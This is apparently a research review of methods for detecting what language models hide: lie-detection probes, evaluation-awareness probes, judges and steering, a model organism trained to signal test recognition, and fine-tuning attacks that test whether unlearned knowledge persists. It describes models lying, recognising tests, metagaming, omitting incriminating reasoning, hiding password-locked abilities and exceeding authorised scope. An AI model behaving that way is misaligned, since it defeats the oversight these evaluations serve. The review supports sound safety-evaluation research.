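In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared a linear probe with a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of activations. They trained both on 1,000 examples of truthful answers and outright fabrications, then tested them on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column gives the AUROC of a linear probe trained on part of each test set, using activations from after the model is asked whether the last response was deceptive. Each cell gives the result at 20% of the model's depth, then at 66%.

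| Lie | Linear | Quadratic | Linear, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human or an AI | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

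None of the four kinds of lie clearly requires the quadratic probe. A linear probe with suitable training data detects three of them almost perfectly. The fourth, wrong answers in a harmful context, is the strongest candidate for requiring a quadratic probe because even the matched linear probe reached only 0.82, but the quadratic probe had no consistent advantage there. For a second model, Gemma-2-27B, the researchers added omissions and exaggerations to the probes' training data. The quadratic probe then did better on denials of dangerous knowledge (0.54 against 0.35), though 0.54 is barely above chance.

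The experiment can't rule out a benefit from nonlinear probes in general, because 1,000 examples may be too few to train one well. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their final probes on 153,000 examples, and their results on SHADE-Arena were still improving at that size. Moustafa and colleagues used only the linear probe when they compared training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, so their comparison doesn't show whether a larger probe would help more with one type than with another.

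### The Othello board

The choice of labels can make information look nonlinear, as it did for a model trained on Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model trained only on lists of moves. The model is never shown the board, but keeping track of it would help predict legal moves. Nonlinear probes recovered whether each square was black, white or empty with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly.

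*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) overturned that conclusion by changing the labels. The model represents the board linearly in terms of whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) were 90.8% accurate at the first layer and 99.5% accurate in the later ones.

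The two kinds of label are easy to convert if one knows whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and white is to move. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a weighted sum of the two can't compute. The results from the nonlinear probes had correctly shown that the activations contained the board, but the probes had done part of the conversion from ownership to colour.

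*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a baseline in which a linear probe receives only a record of where the players have placed discs, without the flips.

| Labels | Placed discs only | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.768 | 0.745 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.808 | 0.986 |

With the original labels, the linear probe on activations did no better than a probe given no information about flips. Someone who used only those labels could have concluded that the model never computed the board state. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a check for a second linear copy of the board state. After the researchers deleted the directions used by the successful probe and retrained the probe, its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three classes.

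Labels for lies can create the same problem, because a yes-or-no answer is false when it differs from the correct answer, which makes falsehood an exclusive-or of the two. If a model stored only the answer it gave and the correct answer, a neural probe for falsehood would succeed by comparing them itself. Training a separate linear probe for each would reveal this.

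## Evaluation awareness: probes compared with what models say and do

A safety test is only useful if the model would behave in much the same way outside it. Evaluation awareness is a model's capacity to distinguish being tested from being in ordinary use. It is one part of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

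The simplest readout is to ask the model. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) includes tasks in which a model must say whether a text comes from testing or deployment. Needham et al. (2025) asked frontier models a similar question about whole transcripts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives their result as an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but they may not do so while taking one.

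The other readouts don't require asking the model a question. A second language model can search the first model's reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested. Researchers can train a probe to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, or add a chosen direction to the model's activations to steer it and record what changes. They can also compare the model's behaviour in situations that look more or less like tests.

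Two of these readouts moved in opposite directions between successive versions of Claude. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after each interaction, the rate at which the model identified tests rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. The rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who only read the reasoning would conclude that the newer model was less aware, although it may just have stopped mentioning what it recognised.

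Evidence about behaviour is mixed too. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. But Knecht and colleagues found that similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

### Six models, one probe and one judge

Heidari and colleagues compared several readouts on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from 16 prompt pairs from Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user") and the other as a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator"). At each layer, the probe's direction is the difference between the mean last-token activations for the two kinds of prompt.

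They tested the probe on 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to assert things they don't believe. At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Picking the best layer after seeing the results raises the probe's AUROC somewhat.

The models' outputs gave a very different impression. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 scored each output for awareness of being tested. A score of 0 meant no awareness, 1 meant weak or ambiguous signs, 2 meant explicit recognition, and 3 meant that the model changed its answer because of that recognition.

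| Model | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 or 3 | Highest possible correlation with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.57% | 5.27% | 0.17% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.73% | 5.17% | 0.10% | 0.39 |
| Olmo3-7B | 96.77% | 3.03% | 0.20% | 0.31 |
| Olmo3-32B | 93.90% | 5.97% | 0.13% | 0.41 |
| Gemma4-31B | 98.70% | 1.20% | 0.10% | 0.20 |
| Nemotron-49B | 99.83% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.07 |

Heidari and colleagues then checked whether the prompts the probe scored as most test-like were the ones that drew remarks. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, stayed between −0.19 and 0.19 at every layer of every model. They concluded that a model's internal distinction between tests and ordinary use doesn't necessarily predict what it will say.

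That figure is less damning than it looks, because so few outputs contained a remark. Suppose the judge flags a share q of outputs (any score above 0), and the probe separates them from the rest with an AUROC of A. If we ignore the small differences among scores of 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is

ρ = (2A − 1) √(3q(1 − q))

Setting A to 1 gives the last column of the table. Only five of Nemotron's 3,000 outputs were flagged, so even a perfect probe could not have exceeded a correlation of 0.07. For Qwen3-32B, the highest correlation in the study (0.188) corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, or 0.26 if the relationship is reversed. That is about as far from chance as the 0.7 that Heidari and colleagues took as evidence of an internal distinction.

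The comparison with random directions is therefore more informative. On Qwen3-32B, the best of several random directions reached a correlation of 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.67. In four of the six models, the best random direction did better than the probe. Taking the best direction makes this a strict baseline, but the results still leave little evidence that the probe predicted remarks.

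Changing the judge's instructions altered its verdicts much more than changing the model did. A second version of the judge used a scale from 0 to 100, with no instruction to choose the lower category when in doubt. It flagged 57% to 67% of outputs from the trained Olmo models, compared with 3% to 6% for the first version. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs that the second version had scored at 75 or more and the first at 0, and only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the others contained reasoning about an assigned role, such as how a shop manager should explain a closure. The second version's scores also correlated only weakly with the probe's (at most 0.17), and for Olmo this can't be explained by a shortage of flagged outputs. But because the second version seems to detect mostly reasoning about roles, its scores can't show whether the probe predicts remarks about tests.

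The probe hardly predicted remarks about being tested, but adding its direction to the activations could produce them. Heidari and colleagues steered four models this way while the models answered MASK prompts. At the most responsive layer, steering towards the evaluation side raised the average judge score by about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some settings produced empty outputs.

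The direction comes from prompts that mention evaluators and tests, so adding it may only have made the models write about that topic. Heidari and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same size. Even with that control, the experiment would show what adding the direction can do, not that the model relies on it in normal operation.

The readouts also differ on when during training Olmo3-32B became more aware of evaluation. The probe already worked on the base model, improved after fine-tuning on example responses and then stayed about the same. The share of flagged outputs also rose after that fine-tuning, from 0.9% to 3.4%, but it rose again to 6.1% after training for reasoning. Steering had its largest effect on the base model.

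### Last token or average?

For Nemotron, changing only which tokens the probes read changed the conclusion. The table gives approximate AUROCs for the same probe directions and the same kinds of prompt.

| Tokens read | Earliest layers | Middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.55 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

An assessor who read the last token in the middle layers would conclude that the probe does not separate tests from ordinary use. Averaging over tokens in those layers does separate them, because an AUROC of 0.3 is as far from chance as 0.7, but the order is reversed, and MASK prompts tend to look more like ordinary use than the real conversations do. When Heidari and colleagues set the threshold using maths problems and trivia questions as the tests, accuracy on MASK fell below chance, so whether the probe scored tests above or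 below ordinary use depended on the benchmark.

An assessor who chooses the layer, tokens and sign after seeing the results can find a distinction in almost any model. Assessors have to make these choices on separate data, or compare the best result with the best that random directions achieve across the same layers, tokens and signs.

### Tests, or things that look like tests?

Benchmark questions often have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, which real users rarely type. A probe trained to separate benchmarks from chats could succeed by detecting the layout. To test this, Devbunova took real requests to chatbots and had a language model rewrite them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. She then trained two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. She trained the standard probe on benchmark questions and ordinary requests. For the paired probe, she added the rewritten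 requests, labelled as deployment, and casual dialogue, labelled as evaluation. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Training | Benchmark questions | Casual dialogue from a test set | Ordinary requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

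The standard probe misclassified nearly all the reformatted requests as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style. Its training labels had confounded layout with whether a request was a test, much as the deception probes' labels had confounded the expected answer with the truth.

The evidence is weak for Devbunova's conclusion that the paired probe learned the underlying context. The casual dialogue consists of opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing whether models can follow a conversation. Without the test questions, these lines contain little to suggest that anyone is testing the model. A probe that classifies all of them as evaluation has more likely learned to recognise MuTual, especially since the training and test examples came from the same sources.

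Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier reported that their probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks as tests. The two studies used different training data and models, so neither result settles whether models recognise safety tests. Recognition matters most for these tests, but a developer who relied on Devbunova's probes would have concluded that the model did not distinguish them from real requests.

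The probe that Heidari and colleagues used avoids part of this problem because the two prompts in each training pair match in style and content. But their test compared MASK with WildChat, which differ in topic, style and length, so the AUROC above 0.7 could partly reflect those differences.

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) partly answer the objection by finding that small models rely on format but larger ones also use context. They asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why, then had another model sort the explanations. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned layout or artificial-looking details such as mock websites. In the largest models, this share was about 60%, and about 35% involved recognising a known benchmark or working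 out the purpose of the prompt.

They also measured how much each token contributed to the classification in two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. This is consistent with less reliance on a few formatting cues in the larger model.

Even so, the largest models mostly gave reasons based on format. The explanations followed a direct question and may not describe how the models reached their answers. Recognising a benchmark from training data also isn't quite the same as understanding context. The study therefore gives some reason to expect larger models to detect more than format, but it doesn't show that probes on those models detect anything else.

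An intervention experiment in the same study supports this. Singh and Chaudhary took 200 prompts that models had confidently classified as tests and tried to change the classification. Rewriting the prompts to remove test-like wording worked 48% of the time on average, steering 27%, and the combination about 70%. Steering was more effective in the largest models, but rewriting still worked more often in all six. The changes in behaviour that the study reports are changes in the model's answer about whether it was seeing a test.

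### Does awareness grow with model size?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that evaluation awareness grows with parameter count according to a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such pattern across 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

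Both studies used nearly the same probe, a difference of means over about 200 pairs of contrasting prompts. They tested it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, averaged the scores over tokens and kept the best layer. Manek also asked each model directly whether the prompts came from testing or deployment.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
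| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The smallest Llama model appears the most evaluation-aware of all 11 models when measured with the probe, but its answers to direct questions are no better than guessing, and only 60% of them were usable. The smallest Gemma model appears the most aware under direct questioning.

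Much of the disagreement about scaling comes from which models are included in the analysis. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5, found that it didn't follow the trend, and left it out of the main analysis because of reports that its training data included some benchmarks. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the prompts in this test and found none, although they may still have been trained on other writing about AI evaluations. Both studies found that Qwen 2.5 doesn't follow the trend. They have no other models in common, so Manek's results for Gemma 2 don't contradict the earlier ones for Gemma 3.

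The metrics also differ. Chaudhary and colleagues used the distance of AUROC above or below 0.5, so a layer at 0.2 counts as much as one at 0.8. Manek reports the highest AUROC, which would not reflect a layer at 0.2. This difference might explain part of the decline in Gemma 2. Chaudhary and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-20B the same prompts in three chat templates, and the developer's default produced a substantially higher peak than the other two. A power law fitted to such numbers describes one procedure applied to one selection of models, so it is a poor basis for forecasting evaluation awareness in future models.

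Manek interprets the gap between the probes and the answers as knowledge that the models don't express. But Manek scored only the words of the answers, so a badly placed cutoff could also explain the gap, as with the small Qwen model that answered YES to every logic question.

### A model with a known signal

None of these studies could check a probe against what the model recognised in a particular conversation. A prompt's source is an imperfect label, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and real users sometimes test chatbots. Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to provide a better label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that print a section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to keep printing the sign in its answer but stop discussing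 tests or the sign in its reasoning.

On the safety benchmark StrongREJECT, the sign normally appeared in 2.6% of answers, but it appeared in 93.9% when the researchers stated in the system prompt that this was an evaluation. When they stated that it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried.

Without such a statement, the sign mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question. It appeared in nearly all answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench. It was more common on prompts where the original model had remarked on a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less common where that model had remarked on someone's intent to test it (−0.09). The organism therefore labels one kind of recognition, and it can't show whether probes would detect a model that recognizes a realistic safety test as a test.

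Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes, all built on the original model, at several points before the sign could appear. They measured how well each probe separated answers with the sign from answers without it within a single dataset, so a probe could not succeed by telling datasets apart. The table shows two probes at the most informative point, just before the model starts its reasoning.

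| Dataset | Probe from remarks in reasoning | Probe from contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The probe in the middle column had the best median of the ten. The probe in the last column uses contrasting prompts from Hua and colleagues, who also supplied the pairs for the six-model study. Testing this second probe only on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, could overstate how good a detector it is, because every prompt in that test begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. When the researchers read the same probe at the start of the reasoning, its AUROC there fell from 0.931 to 0.427.

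More elaborate readouts did little better. A method that translates activations into scores for words related to testing had a median of 0.717, and an activation oracle had 0.632. Both figures come from the best of many variants, so they somewhat overstate performance.

The contrasting-prompts direction was a poor detector but the most effective direction for steering. On EvalAwareBench, where its AUROC was indistinguishable from chance, pushing the activations towards evaluation raised the rate of the sign from 11.7% to 56.4%, and pushing them towards deployment cut it to 0.2%. The six-model study found a similar difference between predicting remarks and producing them. Successful steering therefore does not show that the same direction will work as a monitor.

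The organism's activations may still contain the information despite the low medians. The researchers deliberately kept the probes from learning about the sign, and the extra training may have moved the relevant directions. A probe trained on the sign might do much better, but a developer monitoring an ordinary model wouldn't have the labels to train one. The experiment reproduces that developer's situation, and the existing probes were unreliable in it.

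### The readouts behind laboratory claims

Leading developers now report evaluation awareness for new models, but they measure different things. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated safety tests, and a judge then scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

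This measure combines recognition with influence on behaviour, so it could miss a model that recognises a test and carries on as normal. It also depends on the investigator's interpretation of the activations, and the results from the section-sign organism are a reason to be cautious about such interpretations. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how, or how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour. A reader who knows only that awareness affected some choice in 43% of transcripts can't tell whether the model would behave worse in real use.

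OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the model's written reasoning to detect what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. This readout is harder to trust for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low rate of verbalized metagaming would therefore be weak evidence that Astra doesn't recognise tests. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That is close to Anthropic's 43%, but the figures come from different tests and methods, so they don't show that the two models are about equally aware.

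OpenAI bases its claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope on the model's behaviour. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may have become more reliable, or it may have recognised the test. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would need to vary how test-like the tasks look while keeping the opportunity to overstep the same. In a revision to the system card, OpenAI advises readers to interpret the absence of failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) likewise lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

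## Fine-tuning: telling recovered knowledge from taught knowledge

Prompts and probes leave a model's weights unchanged, so a negative result may only mean that nobody found the right wording, layer or labels. Evaluators often treat fine-tuning as the strongest test of what a model retains because it can overcome more of these obstacles. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the abilities out without it. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning did best, worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well, and steering the activations was ineffective.

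Fine-tuning also takes more work than prompting. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a developer can prompt the same "helpful-only" model to test many abilities, but must repeat capability-specific fine-tuning for each dangerous task.

### A cautious estimate of what prompts can do

Che and colleagues borrowed the safety-engineering principle of testing a system under more stress than it will undergo in use. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. They applied eight unlearning methods and then attacked the resulting models. The table gives scores for five of the methods.

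| Unlearning method | No attack | Best of five prompt attacks | Best of six attacks on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompting alone would suggest that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but fine-tuning attacks were especially effective at recovering it. TAR appears to resist these attacks, but the TAR model had lost much of its fluency, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark compared with 7.8 for the original model. Its resistance is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was selectively removed.

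The earlier 64-of-65 result came from two kinds of fine-tuning, one that updated all the weights and one that trained only small added matrices. Che and colleagues then tried attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these attacks on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 models came from the same base model, so the pattern may differ for other base models.

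An overestimate may be acceptable to a developer estimating risk, but it is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know what the model held before the test, because the training may have supplied the knowledge. In some runs, Che and colleagues trained on biology papers from the collection that the unlearning was meant to remove. Teaching is an unlikely explanation for most of the gain, because a single update on 64 examples raised scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. But without knowing how quickly a model that never had the knowledge would improve, an evaluator can't say how much of the gain was recovered knowledge.

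### Higher scores without recovered knowledge

Even training on unrelated facts can raise a test score. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* with TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies. They turned it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of 200 authors, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model did significantly better on the held-out questions, although it couldn't have known anything about these invented authors beforehand. The same improvement in an unlearned model would look like recovered knowledge.

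Feng and colleagues treat the training and test questions as being about different authors. If they are right, the model must have learned something more general, such as a pattern in how the biographies or the wrong options were written. If some authors appear in both sets, the model may have learned about those authors. Either explanation would make the test misleading.

Multiple-choice tests offer other shortcuts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. The researchers also took models that had never learned the relevant biology and trained them on documents that another model had rewritten to be false. This often raised the models' scores, even though false documents shouldn't teach correct facts. The researchers suspect that the training made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

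The format of the training data also affects recovery. Feng and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to make one model unlearn biology, and papers to make another unlearn it. They then retrained each model on both formats, using only related material that the unlearning was supposed to leave intact. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format.

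The choice of scoring rule can also change whether the same retrained weights appear to have recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues found that retrained models tended to regain the original accuracy when answers were scored by the probabilities of the letters A to D. Recovery was much less consistent when answers were scored by the average log probabilities of their words, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

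### Did the prompt contain the answers?

Feng and colleagues argue that an optimised prompt can also add knowledge. Their example is an experiment by Łucki and colleagues, who searched for a 100-token string that could be placed before any question to make an unlearned model answer correctly. The search used fewer than ten questions, but the string raised accuracy on all of WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%.

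The test has just under 1,300 questions. Specifying one of four options takes log₂4 = 2 bits, so Feng and colleagues estimate the information in the correct answers as

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a string of 100 tokens can hold

100 × log₂32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

They infer that the string alone may have contained enough information to produce the correct answers. If so, the model's score would be weak evidence of what the model had retained.

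Storing enough answers to score 55% would take even less room in the string than they calculated. A key to 520 questions takes 1,040 bits, and guessing on the other 780 would add about 195 correct answers. But having room for an answer key doesn't show that the string contained one. Apart from random choices, the string depended only on fewer than ten questions, the unlearned model and the original model. The letters of ten answers carry at most 20 bits, and the search did not reward storing the answers to other questions. The original model did know many of those answers, but it influenced the search only through its activations on the few questions used, which the search tried to reproduce in the unlearned model. Those activations are unlikely to have conveyed hundreds of unrelated answers.

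A capacity calculation is more useful when the capacity is small, because it can then rule out stored answers as the explanation for a score. A string of ten tokens could store the answers to about 75 questions, too few to explain a score of 55%. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* applies a similar limit to fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, those parameters hold at most 160 to 1,600 bits. This is very little room for a new skill, though it may be enough to teach the model how to format its answers.

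In a follow-up experiment to support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, so that the copy contained many of the answers. They then used the copy and seven questions to optimise a string, and gave the string to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 180 more correct answers.

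They interpret this as the string carrying knowledge from the overfitted copy into the original model. The string may instead have made the original model better at multiple-choice questions, or helped it use biology it already knew. To distinguish these explanations, they could have run the same search on the original model, or on a copy overfitted to a scrambled answer key. If those strings also raised accuracy by about 14 points, the gain could not have come from the correct answers in the overfitted copy.

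Their other results make an effect on test-taking plausible. A string of this kind brought an unlearned model to 53.9% when they scored the answer letters, but only 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out. Whichever explanation is right, the Llama model gained 13.9 points without having unlearned anything, so a similar gain in an unlearned model needn't be the return of suppressed knowledge.

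### Train on some facts, test on others

One way to separate recovery from teaching is to test only facts that the training could not have taught. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) strictly defines removal as complete if the final weights carry no information about the answer. Formally, this means I(U(θ);Y) = 0, where θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards and Y is the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the weights of a model that had completely unlearned the date should not be predictably different.

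Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack:

1. Choose facts that a person could not work out from one another, and apply unlearning to all of them.
2. Split them at random into a training set T and a test set V.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, then test it on V.

If the unlearning hid all the facts in a similar way, learning to answer the questions in T may restore access to V. If it removed them, T should be no help. Their measure of success is

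recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

Giving the original model the same training means that its score also includes any benefit from practising the test format.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They applied unlearning to plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. When unlearning lowered accuracy on material the model was meant to keep by no more than 5%, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried.

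The recovery rate includes correct guesses, so it would be above zero even if all the knowledge had been removed. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions after training on T. A model that only guesses would score 25%, which gives a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 61.6%. Subtracting 25% from both scores gives (61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 81%, which is a better estimate of the share recovered. With these numbers, the conclusion that most of the knowledge survived would still hold.

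Deeb and Roger also tested the method on a case where they knew the information was still in the weights. They taught a model random birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so the model had to store them in the first half. They then froze the first half and applied unlearning only to the second. Unlearning cut accuracy on the targeted birthdays from 98% to 35%, but training on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

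A failed attack is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their attack could miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model, because training the model to reveal some would not reveal the rest. The attack also doesn't suit skills such as coding, which don't divide into independent facts.

Later work suggests that the independence assumption is harder to meet than it seemed. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studies invented families in which some facts follow from others. If T contains the names of Cal's father and his father's mother, a model can deduce the name of Cal's grandmother without having retained it. Feng and colleagues' result on TOFU suggests a subtler problem, since scores can improve even when no such deduction is apparent.

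The remedy for both problems is to train a model that never knew the facts on T and see whether it improves on V. Deeb and Roger did this for the random birthdays and reached at most 31.2% accuracy, which is somewhat inflated because they chose the best result from several learning rates and stages of training. They had no such control for their other datasets, because most of those facts were probably in Llama's pretraining data. The 88% figure therefore depends on their judgement that the sets were independent. That judgement is most convincing for their questions about the years of historical events, where one date reveals little about another and the correct option can't be the longest.

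Random birthdays are a convenient control, but they make unlearning look better than it is. The recovery rate for birthdays was below 35% after two of the three unlearning methods, close to what complete removal would produce if the original model scored nearly 100%. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned through fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to reverse than facts from pretraining, so methods that work on invented facts may not work on dangerous knowledge.

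### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues built a control for knowledge from pretraining by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the data. For the others, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. These made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In some versions, a classifier then restored harmless documents in the final stage. The filtered models had much less of the targeted knowledge, with no apparent loss of general ability.

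The researchers also made versions of the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains a model to divert its activations when it processes dangerous material. They then fine-tuned the filtered and circuit-broken models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the circuit-broken models. Both had the same architecture and training budget, but the filtered models had to learn the material for the first time, so the difference in speed is evidence that the circuit-broken models were recovering knowledge they still held.

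Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, quickly undid the circuit-breaking protection but did not change the filtered models' scores. General encyclopedia articles are unlikely to teach a model the answers to specialised questions about viruses, so the knowledge that returned was almost certainly in the weights already.

The control can also expose false recoveries. O'Brien and colleagues found that an optimised change to the activations raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, even though these models had little knowledge to recover. The attack failed when the models had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives. An evaluator who tried only the multiple-choice attack on an unlearned model might have reported that hidden knowledge had returned. To reduce such errors, O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models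 could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

Deeb and Roger object to tests that count the steps or examples needed to relearn something, because no particular number separates hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. An evaluator can instead compare the unlearned model with a control model, giving both the same training and plotting their scores after each step. If the unlearned model's scores rise much more steeply, that is evidence that it retained the knowledge, while similar curves are consistent with removal.

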